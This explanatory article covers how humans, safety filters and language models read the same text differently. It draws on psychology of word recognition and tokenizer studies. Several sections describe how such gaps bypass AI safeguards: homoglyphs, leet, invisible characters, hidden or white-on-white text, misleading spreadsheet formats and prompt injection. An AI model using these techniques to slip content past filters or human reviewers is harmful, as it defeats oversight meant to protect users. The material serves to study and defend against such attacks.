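# Gaps between human and machine reading, and their use against AI safeguards

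## What does it mean for a person and a machine to read the same text differently?

A computer stores text as a row of numbers, each standing for a character, and displays it as shapes on a screen. People read the shapes, while programs, including the language models behind chat assistants, mostly read the numbers or something derived from them. These readings usually agree. A reading gap occurs when two readers, human or machine, take different things from the same input.

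Most reading gaps are accidents of fonts and file formats, and most do no harm. They matter for AI safety because many of the safeguards around language models depend on reading the input first. For example, a small program checks a request before the model gets it, or a person looks over a document before giving it to an assistant. If the program or person reads the input differently from the model, the model acts on text other than the text that was approved.

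### One word, two routes

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called its code point. The second letter of *garden* is the Latin a (U+0061). Replacing it with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) produces *gаrden*, which looks the same to a reader in most fonts. Different characters that look the same or nearly the same are called homoglyphs.

Unicode deliberately gives separate numbers to letters that look alike but belong to different scripts. The Unicode Standard's *General Structure* chapter separates characters, the abstract units of writing, from glyphs, the shapes that a font draws for them, and the standard gives numbers only to characters. The chapter's example is the letter o, whose Latin, Cyrillic and Greek versions are hard to tell apart in most fonts, but they belong to three scripts, and many older encodings already had separate codes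 for them.

On the way to a person, the altered word first passes through a font, which supplies a glyph for each code point. Layout rules then decide where each glyph goes, in what direction the line runs and where it breaks. Out of this come pixels, and the eye takes in *garden*. The whole process, from stored text to picture, is rendering. The difference between U+0061 and U+0430 disappears at the font: two different numbers go in and one shape comes out. (Not always quite one shape. If the font has no Cyrillic letters, the computer borrows the а from another font, and a sharp eye may notice.)

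The machine starts from the same six numbers but doesn't use a font. If the word is in a web page or a document, a program first pulls out the characters as extracted text. A program may then apply normalisation, which rewrites different encodings of the same content into one standard form. One of Unicode's normalisation forms turns a decorative ⓐ into a plain a, but leaves the Cyrillic а alone because it is a different letter, not a variant of the Latin one.

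Finally, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that are often parts of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each piece. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes most tokenizers as compressors, which keep common words whole and split rarer ones. The Latin *garden* is therefore probably a single token, while the mixed version is split into several, perhaps *g*, *а* and *rden*, though the cuts vary between tokenizers.

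The effect of look-alike letters depends on the machine. A plain search for *garden* won't find the word if it is spelled with them. A small classifier can fail too. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector of machine-written text missed samples it had previously caught after look-alike letters turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones. A large language model may well recover the word from its context.

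Some systems render the page as an image and read that, either with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text back into characters, or with a model that accepts images directly. The machine then works from the same pixels the person sees. This is more expensive than extracting the text, which remains the usual choice. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, puts text extraction at roughly a hundredth of the cost of rendering an Office document and reading the images.

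A person and a machine can also read the same pixels differently. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), software agents completed at least 82.6% of their tasks when they had the true text of the screen. When they worked from screenshots, the success rate of every group of agents fell by at least 29.5 percentage points. The program that read the screenshots got some of the content wrong and put some of it in the wrong order, and either fault alone lowered the success rate.

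### Three readers and the safeguards that depend on them

The human reader may be a user, a moderator or a reviewer. The two machine readers are a filter and a target model. The filter is a program, often a small model, that checks what goes into or comes out of a larger system. The target model is the language model that the filter protects and that acts on the text.

*Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a typical filter. A lightweight guard model reads the user's query before the protected model does and writes a short assessment, which a fixed rule converts into a label of safe, unsafe or controversial. Keeping the guard separate lets it run with little compute and makes its decisions uniform, but it also means that two different models read every query.

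Besides using filters, developers train the target model itself to refuse harmful requests and have people review documents, outputs or actions. Attackers look for ways around all of these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, uses the word "jailbreaks" for adversarial prompting that gets around a model's safeguards. The survey rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks, and it recommends layering safeguards, such as a safety-trained model with an input filter, an output filter and a monitor. Layers add less protection if they all read text the same way. For example, four filters that all work from the same extracted text will all miss a sentence that the extractor dropped.

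### When a gap becomes a bypass

A reading gap does not break anything by itself. Imagine an online word game in which players must describe a garden without using the word, and a filter blocks any message containing *garden*. A player types the version with the Cyrillic а. The filter compares code points, finds no match and lets the message through, and the other players read *garden*. The same message would contain the same gap on a website without this rule, but the gap would have no effect there.

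Stated exactly, the condition has three parts. Call the text that the safeguard's reader takes from an input A, and the text that the acting reader takes from it B, where the acting reader is whoever or whatever produces the effect. A reading gap lets the input past the safeguard when:

- the safeguard passes A;
- the same safeguard would have stopped B;
- the effect comes from B.

A safeguard can also make the opposite error and stop a harmless message because of something that only its own reader took from it. This is a nuisance but does not bypass the safeguard.

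Who the two readers are depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Whose reading it judges | Whose reading produces the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The filter's reading of the request | The target model's reading of the request |
| Output filter | The filter's reading of the answer | The reading of the person who gets the answer |
| Human review of a document | The reviewer's reading of the rendered page | The target model's reading of the extracted text |
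| Refusal training | The target model's reading of the request | The same model's reading of the same request |

The last row, refusal training, is an awkward fit because a single model both judges and acts, so on a strict view there are no two readings to compare. Yet the model can understand a garbled request well enough to answer it without recognizing it as the kind it was trained to refuse. Altıntaş and colleagues cite work in which splitting text into tokens in unusual ways preserved the meaning and still got past safety training. This seems closely related to a reading gap, with both readings inside one system.

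Recent work on documents uses much the same condition. Li compares what an extractor returns with what an Office application shows in its default view, and counts a difference as an attack only if it changes the answer to the user's task. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, split the requirement in two for PDF files. The machine's text must not include material claims that are missing from the visible page or contradict it, and it must not omit visible content whose absence would change the outcome. Both definitions count only material differences, so a lost page number is a reading gap but hardly a security problem.

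### Four ways for readings to differ

Sometimes only people can read the text. If a picnic flyer gives the date and place in ordinary type but has the words "bring a blanket" inside a photograph, an extractor that collects only characters returns the date and place and misses the rest. Li examined ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 12 kinds of location in a file where at least one of them dropped content that a person could see. A filter that relies on such an extractor cannot check the dropped content.

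Text can also be readable by machines but hidden from people. A shopping list in a spreadsheet might have a hidden row that contains *pears*. People who open the file won't see the row, but many extractors still read it, so an assistant that relies on one of them to total the fruit will count the pears. Li found 19 places where text can be hidden this way. Some job applicants already hide text in their résumés that only the AI screener will read. Human review fails as a safeguard here because reviewers don't see the hidden text.

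A person and a machine can also both read an input but get different texts from it. In Li's example, the total cell of a budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000, but an ordinary number format makes Excel display figures in thousands, so a person sees $1,000 and may approve it. Common extractors return the stored number and ignore the format. A scan for hidden text doesn't detect the mismatch because the file contains no hidden text. Li tried files of this kind on four chat assistants and four coding agents, and the mismatch misled every assistant and all but one agent at least nine times in ten.

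A person and a machine can also read the same text in a different order. A PDF file stores fragments of text with coordinates, and their order in the file may not match their order on the page. In an example from Liu and Ming, a person reads a grid of six items along the rows, as A, B, C, D, E, F, but an extractor that follows the order in the file returns A, C, E, B, D, F.

A machine that gets both the picture and the underlying text can still rely on the wrong one. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested agents that receive a screenshot together with the structure of the page. The agents nearly always reported what was on the screen when the structure only described the visible text, but they often reported the structure's value when it held an outdated value for the field they had to read. Qwen3-VL-30B followed the outdated structure at a rate of 0.76. Pages that update themselves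 routinely produce this conflict, even without an attacker.

In the remaining case, the filter and the target model read the text differently, and the person may play no part. If the game's forbidden word is written in circled letters, as ⓖⓐⓡⓓⓔⓝ, whether a model receives *garden* or six rare symbols depends partly on its tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, sources of training data and starting values, but gave each a different tokenizer. They then asked the models simple questions, such as the capital of France, in plain and altered text. With decorative Unicode styling, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average. The model with the tokenizer from XGLM, an older multilingual system, lost only 11%, because that tokenizer first converts styled letters to plain ones.

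These models were not safety filters, but if one were used to filter input for another, the two would take different things from the same characters. This is dangerous when the target model recovers more than the filter does. The language of a text can have a similar effect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that, among guard models whose verdicts changed at all, translating an instruction changed the verdicts more than rewording it in English did.

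### An older version of the problem

This problem arose in computer security long before language models. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. Data crosses a network in small packets. The detection system copies the packets as they pass, reassembles them and searches the result for suspicious strings. The receiving machine reassembles the same packets separately. The design works only if both machines reassemble the packets into the same string.

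The monitor and the receiving machine often did not process packets the same way. Suppose the monitor is searching for the word *garden*, and the sender puts each letter in its own packet. If the sender adds a packet containing an x, with a flaw that the monitor accepts but the receiving machine rejects, the monitor reads *garxden* and the machine reads *garden*. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. In evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the machine accepts, such as the one containing the d, so the monitor reads *garen*. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertions but allows more evasions, and making it more lenient does the opposite. The only real solution is for the monitor to process packets exactly as the receiving machine does.

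For plain mistakes, such as a monitor that never verified checksums, that was easy enough. Other cases were what the two researchers called ambiguous, meaning that the monitor could not settle an important question about a packet without a second source of information. When two fragments overlapped and their contents conflicted, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, in some cases kept the newer. The packets alone could not tell a monitor which string the receiving machine would end up with; it had to know what software that machine ran. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products on the market, and all four were vulnerable to both techniques. (Vern Paxson, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described several of the same attacks at about the same time.)

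Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of mismatch between a PDF's visible page and its extracted text and tried them on seven commercial AI services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them, depending mainly on the software that prepared the document for the model. Like the 1998 monitor, a filter that sees only the file cannot predict what the target model will receive without information about which extractor the service uses.

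The parallel weakens when one of the readers is a person. A monitor can, at least in principle, copy the packet rules of Windows NT, but nobody has a complete set of rules for what a person will see on a page.

### Attacks in which everyone reads the same words

Many attacks on language models involve no reading gap. A user may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, wrap a request in a story, or split a task into innocent-looking steps. The person, the filter and the target model all read the same words in such a prompt. If the safeguard fails, the error is in how it judges those words, so a better extractor or a cleaner encoding would not help.

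To test whether a reading gap contributed to a bypass, one can type out in plain letters what the acting reader took from the input and give that text to the safeguard. If the safeguard now rejects it, a reading gap contributed to the bypass. If the safeguard still accepts it, the cause was persuasion, role-play, or a rule that didn't cover the case.

Only some prompt injections create a reading gap. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its user's. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates direct delivery, where the attacker types into the system, from indirect delivery, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the system will later read. McHugh also distinguishes camouflage that makes content look legitimate, such as a plausible bug report, from camouflage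 that hides or transforms the text so that a person or filter does not detect it. Only the second kind creates a reading gap. A résumé with white text on a white background uses both kinds, because the document looks legitimate and the recruiter cannot see the white text.

Prompt injection can occur without a reading gap, as when an instruction appears in plain black type in the middle of an email, where a person reading it may well spot it. Li's budget spreadsheet shows that a reading gap can also occur without prompt injection. The spreadsheet contains no instructions, so there is nothing for an instruction detector to find.

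## How do people recognise words, and what do they overlook?

Experiments suggest that skilled readers recognise a word by identifying its letters, several at once, even though reading feels like taking in whole words at a glance. Their knowledge of words helps them see the letters. This lets them read badly damaged text, but it also leads them to miss errors, which matters wherever a safeguard consists of a person looking at a page.

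### Words through their letters

According to an old and popular idea, readers recognize a word by its outline, the pattern made by tall letters such as d and letters that hang below the line, such as p. *The Science of Word Recognition* (Larson, 2005) cites a 1997 history of silent reading that presented this idea as modern psychology, although psychologists had by then moved on to models based on letters.

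In a direct test published in 2003, Pelli, Farell and Moore showed people words and single letters in very faint print. Longer words were no easier to make out, although they have more ink and a more distinctive outline, which should help anyone who reads by outline. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, how well people read the words depended entirely on how well they could identify the individual letters. Compared with an ideal observer that uses all the information in the print, readers were half as efficient when a word had twice as many letters. Familiarity did not remove this handicap, even for the five most common three-letter words.

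Word outlines may still help readers a little. Matt Davis, of the same MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, cites evidence that CaSe MiXiNg, which changes a word's outline but leaves its letters in place, slows reading substantially.

### Why a letter is easier to see inside a word

In the 1880s James McKeen Cattell, working in Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig, found that people processed briefly shown words just as efficiently as single letters. According to *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, a review of this research, the result led Cattell to question whether letters played any part in recognizing words.

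The advantage for words over random letters might have come entirely from good guessing rather than from seeing, and researchers took most of a century to rule this out. Someone who sees only the T, L and E in a flash of TABLE can guess the rest because few English words fit, but nobody can guess the missing letters of a random string like TJQPZ.

Reicher, in 1969, and Wheeler, in 1970, tested word recognition in a way that stopped people from using their knowledge of English to guess letters. *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research* (Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues, 2024) explains the design with the word TABLE. The word appears for perhaps a twentieth of a second, and the viewer must then choose whether its first letter was T or C. Knowing English doesn't help, because both letters make a word, TABLE or CABLE. In other trials the viewer sees TJQPZ, or a T alone, and gets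 the same choice. People chose correctly more often when the letter had appeared in a word, which psychologists call the word superiority effect. When Mezrich ran the test under Reicher and Wheeler's conditions, accuracy was 6.1% higher for words than for single letters.

Guessing inflates the advantage for words when an experiment allows it. Jordan and colleagues report that the advantage grew considerably when people named the letters instead of choosing between two. They also found several recent studies that claimed to use the Reicher-Wheeler method but left out the matched pair of letters, which is what controls for guessing.

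In *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) proposed a mechanism for recognising letters and words, and simulated it on a computer. The model has three levels: visual features (the strokes of a letter), letters and words. It has a node for each letter in each position and for each of 1,179 four-letter words. Each node has an activation, a number between −0.2 and 1. Active nodes excite consistent nodes, raising their activation, and inhibit inconsistent ones, lowering it. For example, the node for an initial T excites every word that begins with T and inhibits the others. The word nodes all inhibit one another, because only one word can be in one place.

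At each step the program adds up the excitation reaching a node, subtracts the inhibition, and calls the result *n*. When *n* is positive, the node's activation *a* changes as follows, where *r* is the node's resting level:

new *a* = *a* − 0.07(*a* − *r*) + *n*(1 − *a*)

The middle term pulls the node back towards its resting level. The last term pushes the node up, by less and less as the node nears its maximum. Common words have a slightly higher resting level than rare ones, so they start with an advantage.

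Feedback from words to letters produces word superiority. McClelland and Rumelhart's example is the word WORK with its last letter partly obscured, so that the visible strokes fit either K or R. At first, the nodes for K and R become active together. But WORK is a word and WORR isn't, so the node for *work* soon becomes active and sends excitation back to its own letters. By about the fourth step, K has started to become more active than R, and it ends up much more active. Someone asked for the last letter would very probably answer K. A letter shown alone gets no such feedback because it isn't part of a word.

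The same feedback explains why people also see letters well in invented but pronounceable strings such as MAVE. MAVE has no node of its own, but it shares most of its letters with words such as *gave* and *save*, and the nodes for these words all feed a little activation back to the shared letters.

Word superiority holds for words in capitals, in lower case or in a mixture, which is further evidence against the outline theory. But it depends on a crisp display followed by a patterned mask. With dim or low-contrast letters, the advantage over nonwords becomes small and the advantage over single letters reverses, so the faint-print experiment of 2003 conflicts with word superiority less than it first seems to. Starrfelt, Petersen and Vangkilde (2013), in *Don't words come easy?*, found that people processed one word faster than one letter, but perceived letters more easily than words when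 several items appeared at once.

McClelland later acknowledged that the 1981 model could not account for some data that simple probabilistic reasoning explained easily. But its general idea, that knowledge of words influences how people perceive letters, is still the usual explanation.

### Does the order of letters matter?

In September 2003 a message written in words with jumbled letters spread online. It claimed that research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place, because people read the word as a whole. Researchers at the MRC unit in Cambridge, which studies reading, had never heard of this research and eventually traced the idea to a PhD thesis from Nottingham.

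Rawlinson (1976), in *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, gave adults and children passages with some letters of each word shuffled or replaced by x's. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters largely regardless of their position, and can recognise a word from enough of its letters even when some are in the wrong place. He did not conclude that people read words whole. Larson (2005), in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*, points out that the jumbled-word message undermines its own explanation that people read words whole, because jumbling destroys a word's outline and people can still read it.

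The claim about letter order is also wrong. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) recorded the eye movements of thirty students reading eighty sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had letters swapped.

| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | none |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
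| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half of them reported a few words they hadn't understood. Letter swaps probably hinder reading more than these results suggest, since most words in each sentence were intact. Compound words are harder to read when the swapped letters span the join, as in *susnhine*, than when they sit beside it, as in *sunhsine*.

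The famous message is easy to read partly because of how its writer jumbled it. In the sentence about how the rest of a word can be a total mess, eight of the fifteen words have all their letters in order. Most of the others have only small shifts that preserve the sound, and the text is predictable. The MRC researchers used the same rule to write a harder example, "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which most people will struggle to read. Some jumbles have more than one solution. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats.

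According to one account from the MRC unit, readers gather noisy evidence only until they have enough to identify the word. Someone who has R, E, A and D but isn't yet sure whether E or A comes first can stop, because *raed* isn't a word. A computer model built on this principle reads the Cambridge message correctly but still classifies *raed* as a nonword.

People can usually tell when letters or words have been swapped, but it takes them effort. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) put strings of letters on road signs in a driving simulator and asked participants whether each was a real word. Participants found *Hihgway*, which swaps two letters of *Highway*, harder to reject than *Hifpway*, which replaces them. In *Transposed-word effects when reading serially*, Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues (2022) describe a similar effect with whole words. Readers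 are slower and less accurate in rejecting "the white was cat big" than "the white was cat slowly", because only the first can be made into a correct sentence by swapping two words.

### Wrong letters and borrowed digits

Replacing letters slows readers far more than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser in which replacing letters inside a word with similar-looking ones, as in *pncblem*, doubled reading time. Using dissimilar letters in the same position, as in *prkylem*, tripled it, and a dissimilar first letter, as in *fyoblem*, quadrupled it. If readers could rely on context alone, the particular letters would hardly matter. Rayner and colleagues therefore take the difference between reordering and replacing letters as evidence that the specific letters are critical, a point Grainger and Whitney had also made in 2004.

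Comprehension suffered in all of those conditions except the one with look-alike letters inside the word. In that condition, readers slowed down but still got the meaning, which would suit someone disguising a word from a filter.

Digits can work as look-alikes too. In the spelling known as leet, which began in the early 1980s, 4 stands for A and 3 for E. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, note that much of it developed to get past filters, with spellings such as *l0tt3ry*. They tested whether the digits activate the word before a reader has time to work it out. Spanish students who had never learned leet looked at a row of hash marks. A string such as M4T3R14L then appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to report it, and the word MATERIAL replaced it. The students pressed a button to show whether the final string was a word.

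In the second of two experiments, participants took an average of 558 milliseconds to respond when the hidden string was MATERIAL and 563 when it was M4T3R14L. They took 599 when it was M6T2R76L, whose digits don't resemble the missing letters. Symbols worked as well as digits, with an average of 556 milliseconds for a version that used a triangle for A and a euro sign for E. Resemblance to the letters therefore mattered, while numerical value apparently didn't. The first experiment instead compared leet with a string containing wrong letters, and leet's advantage was only 13 milliseconds. Both experiments measured the first moments of recognition, so they don't show that a page of leet is effortless to read.

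People confuse similar-looking letters even in words they know. *Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification* reports a Reicher-Wheeler test in which the two letters people chose between sometimes looked alike. People made more errors when they did, and the increase was about the same in words, pronounceable nonwords and strings of consonants. The surrounding letters still affected accuracy much more than the resemblance did.

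### Crowding, small print and faint print

All of this assumes that the letters reach the reader in usable form. For most of the page, at any given moment, they don't.

Pelli and Tillman (2008), in *The uncrowded window of object recognition*, describe recognition in two steps. The visual system detects simple features, such as strokes, and then combines them into objects. When objects stand too close together, it combines features from several of them, and the viewer sees a jumble. This is crowding. The spacing needed to avoid it is roughly half the distance from the point where the eye is looking, so a letter ten degrees away needs about five degrees between itself and its neighbors. Herman Bouma reported the rule in 1970. (His name is also the one that became attached, through "Bouma shape", to the outline theory.)

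The farther letters are from the point of gaze, the more widely spaced they must be for a reader to identify them. Because text is evenly spaced, readers can identify letters only in a small central window, which they move along the line about four times a second. Pelli and Tillman found that in people without dyslexia, reading speed in letters per second is close to four times the number of letters in this window. By that rule, the students who read 255 words a minute took in six or seven characters at each stop. In one of Pelli and Tillman's demonstrations, wrong letters replace the text outside the window, and a reader looking at the center can't detect the change.

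Crowding may also explain why damage to a word's first or last letter disrupts reading more than damage in the middle. Those letters have a neighbor on only one side, so they are easier to identify, and readers lose more information when they are wrong.

Reading speed stays constant over a sixfold range of text sizes, then drops sharply as print gets smaller. In 1985, Pelli attributed the drop to limited sharpness of vision. Later measurements with widely and normally spaced text showed that the drop occurs at a particular spacing between letters, whatever their size. Typographers seem to have known this in practice, since they routinely add space between letters in smaller text.

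Unlike crowding, low contrast can make text invisible. A reviewer can still see a crowded footnote as texture and knows to look more closely, but has no reason to look again at text too faint to detect.

Turning a page upside down also slows reading, though most people can still read it. The ink, spacing and contrast stay the same, but readers have had little practice with letters in that position, and some letters turn into others, such as n into u and p into d.

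### Letters made of moving dots

People can also recognise a letter from motion alone. For example, a screen can be covered with random black and white dots that drift left inside the outline of a large G and right everywhere else. A person watching the screen sees the G, although any single frame shows only random dots.

The visual system compares the image from one moment to the next and registers a direction and speed for each small region. It then groups neighboring regions that move alike and sees the edge of a shape where the motion changes. Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described this tendency in 1923, and psychologists call it grouping by common fate. Fifty years later, Gunnar Johansson demonstrated it by filming people in the dark with small lights on their joints. A still frame looks like scattered dots, but once the film runs, viewers recognize a person walking.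 The grouping requires enough dots and consistent motion, but no knowledge of letters or words. It fails on a screenshot, so text made of moving dots is a natural test for machines that work from still images.

### What goes unnoticed

An error can slow readers down without their noticing it. Davis notes that people are often unaware of jumbled spellings, even though these slow reading by 11%. He also quotes the reading researcher Marilyn Adams, who wrote that eye movements show the visual system tends to catch "the slightest misspelling". These observations are compatible because an eye tracker picks up delays that the reader would never report. A human safeguard, however, depends on what the reviewer consciously notices, and one fast reader in Rawlinson's research noticed only four or five errors on a whole page of muddled text.

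The fourth word of the Cambridge message, *rscheearch*, for example, has one c and one h too many to be a jumble of *research*. Larson made fun of researchers who think *research* has two h's. Readers who took the jumbled word for *research*, or for *researcher* as the MRC unit's computer model did, overlooked some of its letters.

Readers pay the least attention to short, common words. People who search a sentence for a particular letter are more likely to miss it in words such as *the*. Readers look directly at most words about 85% of the time, but at such function words only about 35% of the time, so they may never look directly at a changed letter in *the*. They may also miss changes in familiar passages, because predictable words are easier to recover when damaged, and a reader who recovers a word without effort has less reason to notice the damage.

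Most of these people were reading for meaning or making quick decisions about single words. A reviewer who expects tampering will read more slowly and should catch more of what is visible. But even careful reading can't reveal homoglyphs that look identical in the font being used.

### Readers differ

Much of this research comes from languages written in the Roman alphabet, and *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* notes that most work on letter position has tested young adults. Results from elsewhere can be quite different.

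In European languages, briefly flashing a word with two letters swapped helps people recognize the correctly spelled word that follows. *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic* says this benefit is consistently absent when readers of Hebrew or Arabic decide whether a string is a word. Most words in these languages grow from a root, usually of three consonants, whose order distinguishes one root from another. In Arabic, words formed from *k-t-b* relate to writing, while words formed from *k-b-t* relate to suppressing. *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* says these readers need precise evidence about letter order because they could otherwise activate the wrong root.

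*Parafoveal processing of orthographic, morphological, and semantic information during reading Arabic*, an eye-movement experiment, supports the explanation. It gave readers an altered preview of a word just before they looked at it. Readers looked at the word for longer when the preview had swapped root letters. The delay was longest when the swap produced another real root, longer even than after an unrelated preview. A scrambled text like the Cambridge message would therefore be harder to read in Arabic.

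Word recognition also varies with reading skill. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* cites work in which swapped letters affected skilled child readers more than they affected less skilled ones. Pelli and Tillman report that the central window widens greatly during childhood and varies considerably among adults. When people stare at the o in *uncrowded*, some can make out only *row*, while many can read all nine letters.

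Most of the readers with dyslexia in their data had narrower windows than others of the same age. But they read at less than half the speed their windows predicted, so something else must also slow them, perhaps trouble with the sounds of words or longer pauses between eye movements. Eyesight also affects reading. Crowding may explain much of the difficulty in strabismic amblyopia, a condition in which a misaligned eye develops poor vision. People with low vision may use a high-contrast display that replaces a page's colors, which can reveal text hidden by matching its color to the background.

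Blind readers often use a screen reader, a program that turns a page into speech or Braille. It works mainly from the page's characters and structure, so its user receives something much closer to extracted text than to the rendered page. Words inside a photograph may be missing unless someone has written a description. A moderator who uses a screen reader could hear a white-on-white sentence that a sighted colleague can't see, but be puzzled by M4T3R14L, which the colleague reads with little trouble.

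## How do language models read damaged text, and why can filters lag behind them?

A person who reads *gadren* in a sentence sees *garden* with two letters swapped. For a language model, the two spellings can differ much more, because its tokenizer may split them into pieces that have almost nothing in common. Large models often recover the word anyway, but the small models commonly used as filters do so less often, so damaged text can pass a filter unrecognized and reach a target model that can read it.

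### From letters to tokens

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large body of text before the model's training begins. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this many thousands of times, treating each new piece as a unit. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) notes that large language models often start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that no input falls outside the vocabulary.

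The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same joins in the order it learned them. Suppose it has learned only five joins, in this order: *a* + *r*, *e* + *n*, *d* + *en*, *g* + *ar* and *gar* + *den*.

| Input | Joins that apply | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| garden | all five | garden |
| gadren | only *e* + *n* | g, a, d, r, en |
| garden, with an invisible character after the r | the first four | gar, the invisible character, den |

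A real vocabulary has far more joins, so *gadren* would probably split into bigger pieces, but none of them would be *garden*. The numbers that the model looks up for the token *garden* don't record how the word is spelled, so the model has to learn from its training text that *g*, *a*, *d*, *r* and *en* in a row probably mean *garden*.

A change that readers barely notice can therefore alter several tokens. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect in five families of tokenizer. At a low rate of damage, altering one character changed about three tokens, while deleting a whole word changed between one and two. At matched rates, altering characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words. Most people would consider a deleted word more disruptive, since a missing word can remove meaning and a wrong letter rarely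 does.

To check that tokenization was responsible, Tao and colleagues used the same recipe to train one model that reads single characters and three that read word pieces. With a tenth of the characters replaced, the character-based model kept 70% of its score on a test of sentence similarity, while the others kept 49–55%. Tokenization wasn't the only factor, though. A deleted word shifted the model's internal representation about three times as much as an altered character that disturbed the same number of tokens.

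### Translation systems that could not read typos

Neural networks used to be very bad at reading damaged text. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) damaged the French, German and Czech text of TED talks and gave it to systems that translated into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Nematus, a leading system that used word pieces, scored 34.2 on clean German. Swapping one pair of neighboring inner letters in every word of at least four letters cut its score to 3.4, and misspellings collected from real writers cut it to 10.7.

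They also tried a German version of the jumbled Cambridge message. Google Translate's attempt ended with "the utterance and the lukewarm boorstbaen stmimt". A native German speaker who had never seen the message translated it without trouble. Spell-checking the input helped only somewhat. It raised Google Translate's score on misspelled French from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 for clean French, and made the Czech translations slightly worse.

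Two of the three systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested on damaged text worked from single characters, so they had no word pieces to break, but they failed too. The larger problem was that all three had trained on clean text. A system trained on one kind of damage coped with that kind but usually still failed on the others.

By 2023 this had changed a good deal. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues had models restore scrambled sentences and answer questions about scrambled passages, and reported that GPT-4 handled such text almost perfectly. This is probably partly because large models train on enormous amounts of web text, including typos. English also helps. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) examined how often scrambling the inside of a word makes it indistinguishable from another word, as with *form* and *from*. Few English words can be confused this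 way, and those that can tend to occur in such different contexts that the right one is obvious.

### Arithmetic in scrambled English

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, pushed the damage much further. They took GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers, and damaged the problems while leaving the instructions clean. They used three kinds of damage:

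- **Typos.** In each chosen word they deleted an inner letter, replaced another with a look-alike or a nearby key, swapped two neighbors and inserted a random letter. *World* might become *w0adl*.
- **Shuffling.** They put all the letters of a word in random order, including the first and last.
- **Invisible characters.** They added one, two or three after every visible character. The page looks the same to a person, but the tokenizer can no longer join any letters.

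Shuffling the letters within words turned the opening of one problem from "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" into "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". The typos and shuffling affected 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the words with at least three letters and left numerals intact.

The table shows the percentage of problems that each of some of the models solved. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

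| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | One invisible character per visible one | Three per visible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
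| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best model's score fell by only four percentage points when the letters of every eligible word were randomly shuffled. Zhuo and colleagues call such text almost unreadable for people, though they didn't time any human readers. A patient person could work out the robe problem as a puzzle, but nobody would read a page of such text at close to normal speed.

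Typos did far more harm than shuffling. A shuffled word still has all its letters, so most of the information needed to identify it remains. Deleting and replacing letters destroys some of that information, and after four such edits to every word, little is left in the text to help a model identify the words from context.

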